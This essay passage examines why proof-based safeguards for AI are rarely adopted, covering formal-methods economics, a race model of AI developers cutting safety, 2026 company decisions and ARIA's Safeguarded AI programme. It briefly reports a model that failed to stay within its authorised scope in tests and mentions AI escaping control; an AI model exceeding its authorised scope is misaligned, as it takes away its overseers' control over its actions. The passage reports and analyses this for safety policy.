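Companies that sell formal methods have direct evidence about the second premise. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* draws on years of sales calls, most of which ended without a project that would have helped the client. It attributes this to clients weighing costs against benefits fairly rationally and often deciding that proofs aren't worth the cost.

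Proof projects are hard to sell partly because their benefits come late. A few tests will probably find a few bugs in the first week, whereas a proof project begins with definitions and lemmas, and most of the benefit arrives only when the main theorem is proved. A client with a small budget may get only some definitions. When the salesman then suggests four times as much time and eight times as much money, the client usually doesn't go ahead.

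Many clients also see almost no value in extra correctness. They have already allowed for the cost of bugs, or have designed their systems to survive them. One leader at a maker of high-assurance systems believed that the company's products were already more reliable than its competitors', and that reliability did not win or lose it any sales. But the company could not sell its product at all without compliance testing, for which its engineers had to write millions of tests by hand.

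Buyers also struggle to judge how much a proof guarantees. When Galois verified part of Amazon's cryptographic library, it gave the client a page of 30 or 40 caveats. Such caveats tend to disappear as engineers explain the result to managers and managers explain it to the press office. If customers can't tell a strong theorem from a weak one, the market can't reward developers for proving the stronger one.

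Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, reports that even most people who build high-assurance software don't use formal methods. He thinks full proof is a waste of money for most of the industry, because getting a program 90, 95 or 99 per cent correct is far cheaper than getting it completely correct. He cites IronFleet as an example of rapid progress. Its developers wrote 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day.

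AI has since made proofs much cheaper. Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify parts of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. This weakens the cost objection, but a client who saw no value in correctness at the old price may still not want to change how the company works. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what would do most for the security of AI systems. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, behind measures such as sharing information about incidents and setting permissions for AI agents. Gekker and colleagues also warn that organisations may not adopt existing fixes because they are expensive or hard to integrate.

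### Where customers insist on assurance

Aviation and rail show that buyers will pay for safety when they have to. An airline cannot fly a new type of airliner until regulators certify it. Regulators expect the airliner's software to meet a standard called DO-178C, which requires more evidence for software whose failure would have worse consequences. The standard does not require formal proof, but a supplement published in 2011 lets manufacturers replace some tests with proofs. Airbus had already done this for parts of the A380's software, so a proof could save it the cost of the tests it replaced.

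In 1998, the Paris transport operator RATP opened a driverless metro line whose safety-critical software had machine-checked proofs. The European standard for railway software highly recommends formal methods for the most critical functions. Railways are a favourable case because engineers can state the main safety rules exactly and a train can usually stop when something goes wrong. A single operator also chooses the signalling for every train on the line, so no supplier can win passengers by running faster trains with unproven software on the same track.

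Sometimes the lack of a safety guarantee prevents adoption. Millions of car batteries and heat pumps could help balance Britain's electricity grid if AI controllers coordinated them. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that grid operators have not adopted one promising method, multi-agent reinforcement learning, because it comes with no safety guarantees. The researchers were not neutral, since they had won a grant to supply those guarantees. Their claim is still plausible, because grid operators are held responsible for every blackout and gain little from a controller that performs very well only most of the time.

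The second premise therefore holds unless a licence or buyers' own losses force them to consider the harm. Much of the possible harm from the most capable AI models would fall on people who neither buy nor develop them.

### A race in which caution loses

Developers who want to be careful may still cut corners if they fear that a rival will. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*.

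In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

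Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses ε/n.

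Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that is more than 1. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model for two other cases as well. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for µ = 2:

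| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here, although in the middle case extra teams can lower it if capability matters enough. Knowledge also raises the risk, which surprised the researchers. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing has to consider that it might have won without cutting safety.

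The model assumes the first two premises of the adoption argument, that safety always slows a team down and that the fastest team always wins. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half as much, cutting safety by ε would raise a team's chance of winning by only ε/2µ. The five hostile teams would then choose s = 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. In a race, making a moderate safeguard slow teams down less can therefore do more good than inventing a perfect one that slows them too much for any team to use it.

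### Objections to the race model

The teams choose once, at the same time, so they cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading company gets further ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pausing can be an equilibrium. Pausing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a company that resumes racing builds a larger lead before its rival notices.

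Other models reach a much bleaker result from a similar starting point. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect any player's decision, and they race however large it is. The result depends on whether one company's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. Holding back gains a company nothing if a rival will deploy the same dangerous system anyway, but it may save them both if the rival will see the pause and pause too.

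The result about knowledge has not held up well as a general rule. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports later work in which making capabilities public reduces the risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and a team that cuts corners is almost sure to win. Armstrong and his co-authors did not claim that their model settled the matter, and they mentioned that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

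A disaster in their model also hurts everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the team that skipped its precautions suffers the setback, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out and refuse the product. Both changes give careless teams a reason to slow down, but they fit a chatbot leaking its users' secrets better than an AI escaping everyone's control. In a discussion headed *ai arms race*, a reader of the original paper objected that developers may need some safety to make an AI effective in the real world. If so, c and s are not always opposed, at least for faults that customers notice.

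There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. An analysis that had not been planned in advance found that players tended to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. This fits the idea that fear of losing drives risk-taking, but volunteers in a short game are a poor guide to how companies behave, and they were risking only their own payoffs.

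### Two decisions by AI developers in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This roughly matches the race model's prediction that a team gives up some caution when a rival is close behind.

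The model does not so easily predict OpenAI's decision in September to hold back a finished AI system while its rivals were releasing theirs. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

Neither decision involved a formal proof, so neither shows whether a company would accept a weaker model in return for a guarantee. Anthropic changed a policy about what it might do later, whereas OpenAI responded to a fault it had already found. That fault would also bother customers, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Shelving an upgrade also costs a company much less than halting all development, because it can keep selling its current model. The two cases suggest that developers will slow down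 somewhat when they have evidence of a particular danger, but are reluctant to promise this in advance while rivals can continue.

Two laboratory heads have described the problem in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that such a pause would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

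### How ARIA changed its plan

The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to disprove the adoption argument by example. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas like power grids and drug trials. Its leaders hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through proof-checking gatekeepers.

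To supply the AI for this, Dalrymple planned to give £18 million to one non-profit with strong security and governance. Several teams received money to spend three and a half months writing proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the final applications were due, ARIA cancelled the competition. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasons. Each new model from the leading companies had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon exist without its help. He already thought he would probably select no team, and when he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

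The money went to general tools for writing and checking mathematical models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but let the existing ones run to their scheduled end. The programme had hoped to show that people could get the benefits of AI through a much safer channel than an open chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not be made openly available. If anyone can use such a model directly, adding a safer channel leaves most of the danger in place. This is the fourth premise of the adoption argument, and the programme's leaders had come to accept that it applied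 to their original plan.

Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme had shown that this could work, when verified components withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann's programme sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them, in a call for new projects that closed on 1 July 2026. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

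ARIA's change of course shows that leading advocates of gatekeepers stopped expecting the world to adopt them in time. It does not show that guaranteed AI systems perform badly, because none had yet competed with an unguaranteed one. The advocates' new plan needs much less agreement, because each operator who installs a verified component benefits whatever the AI companies do.

### Making safety pay

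A legal requirement changes the second premise directly, as compliance testing did for the manufacturer that saw no value in reliability. In the race model, if a regulator held all five hostile teams to s = 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 10 per cent and the most capable team would still win. But the regulator would need authority over every team and a way to measure s. A law that requires a proof also has to name a specification, and companies would have little reason to go beyond it.

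The effect of a safety rule also depends on what it requires. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories trying to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if they race. Requiring each laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers that chance to 54 per cent. Holding all three to the same limit on the share of computing power used for capability research lowers it to 4 per cent, mainly by giving safety research more time. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan also finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all of them. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan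 expects it to slow development only a little.

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. Suppose an accident would do £1 billion of damage, and a guarantee would cut its yearly probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. A developer who has to pay for all the damage saves £9.9 million a year on average by adopting the guarantee, so it could give up almost that much profit each year to do so. A developer with only £100 million in assets can't pay more than that, so it saves less than £1 million a year on average and may decide against the guarantee. Liability therefore works worst for the largest accidents, and there might be nobody left to sue after a global catastrophe.

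Compulsory insurance helps safer systems get adopted because the premium is due before any accident, and an insurer can charge less for a system with a good proof. But insurers base premiums on past claims, and there are none for a kind of accident that has never happened. Identical copies of a system can also fail together, as WPA2 devices did, so one flaw could bankrupt the insurer.

Another approach is to make losing the race less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines an agreement in which companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits. In the race model, this reduces e, which measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. For five teams that know nothing about one another's capabilities, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. The agreement works only if it still binds a company that has just become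 immensely powerful.

Companies might also slow down if each could verify that the others had done so. *Racing to Ruin* models two rational companies that will both stop once the danger is high enough, provided they see each other's actions immediately. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster. At middling levels of trust, however, faster news can lead each company to wait for the other to stop first.

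Formal methods could give rivals some evidence that a laboratory is keeping to an agreed limit. The laboratory might publish a proof that its training software enforces the limit, along with a signature from a secure chip showing that its computers run that software. Cryptographers can build proofs that outsiders can check without learning the laboratory's secrets. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, and points out that a proof is of little use unless other organisations are prepared to rely on it. Rivals would also need to know that the proof covers all of the laboratory's computers. A proof about declared machines cannot rule out an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would still have to trace chips and electricity.
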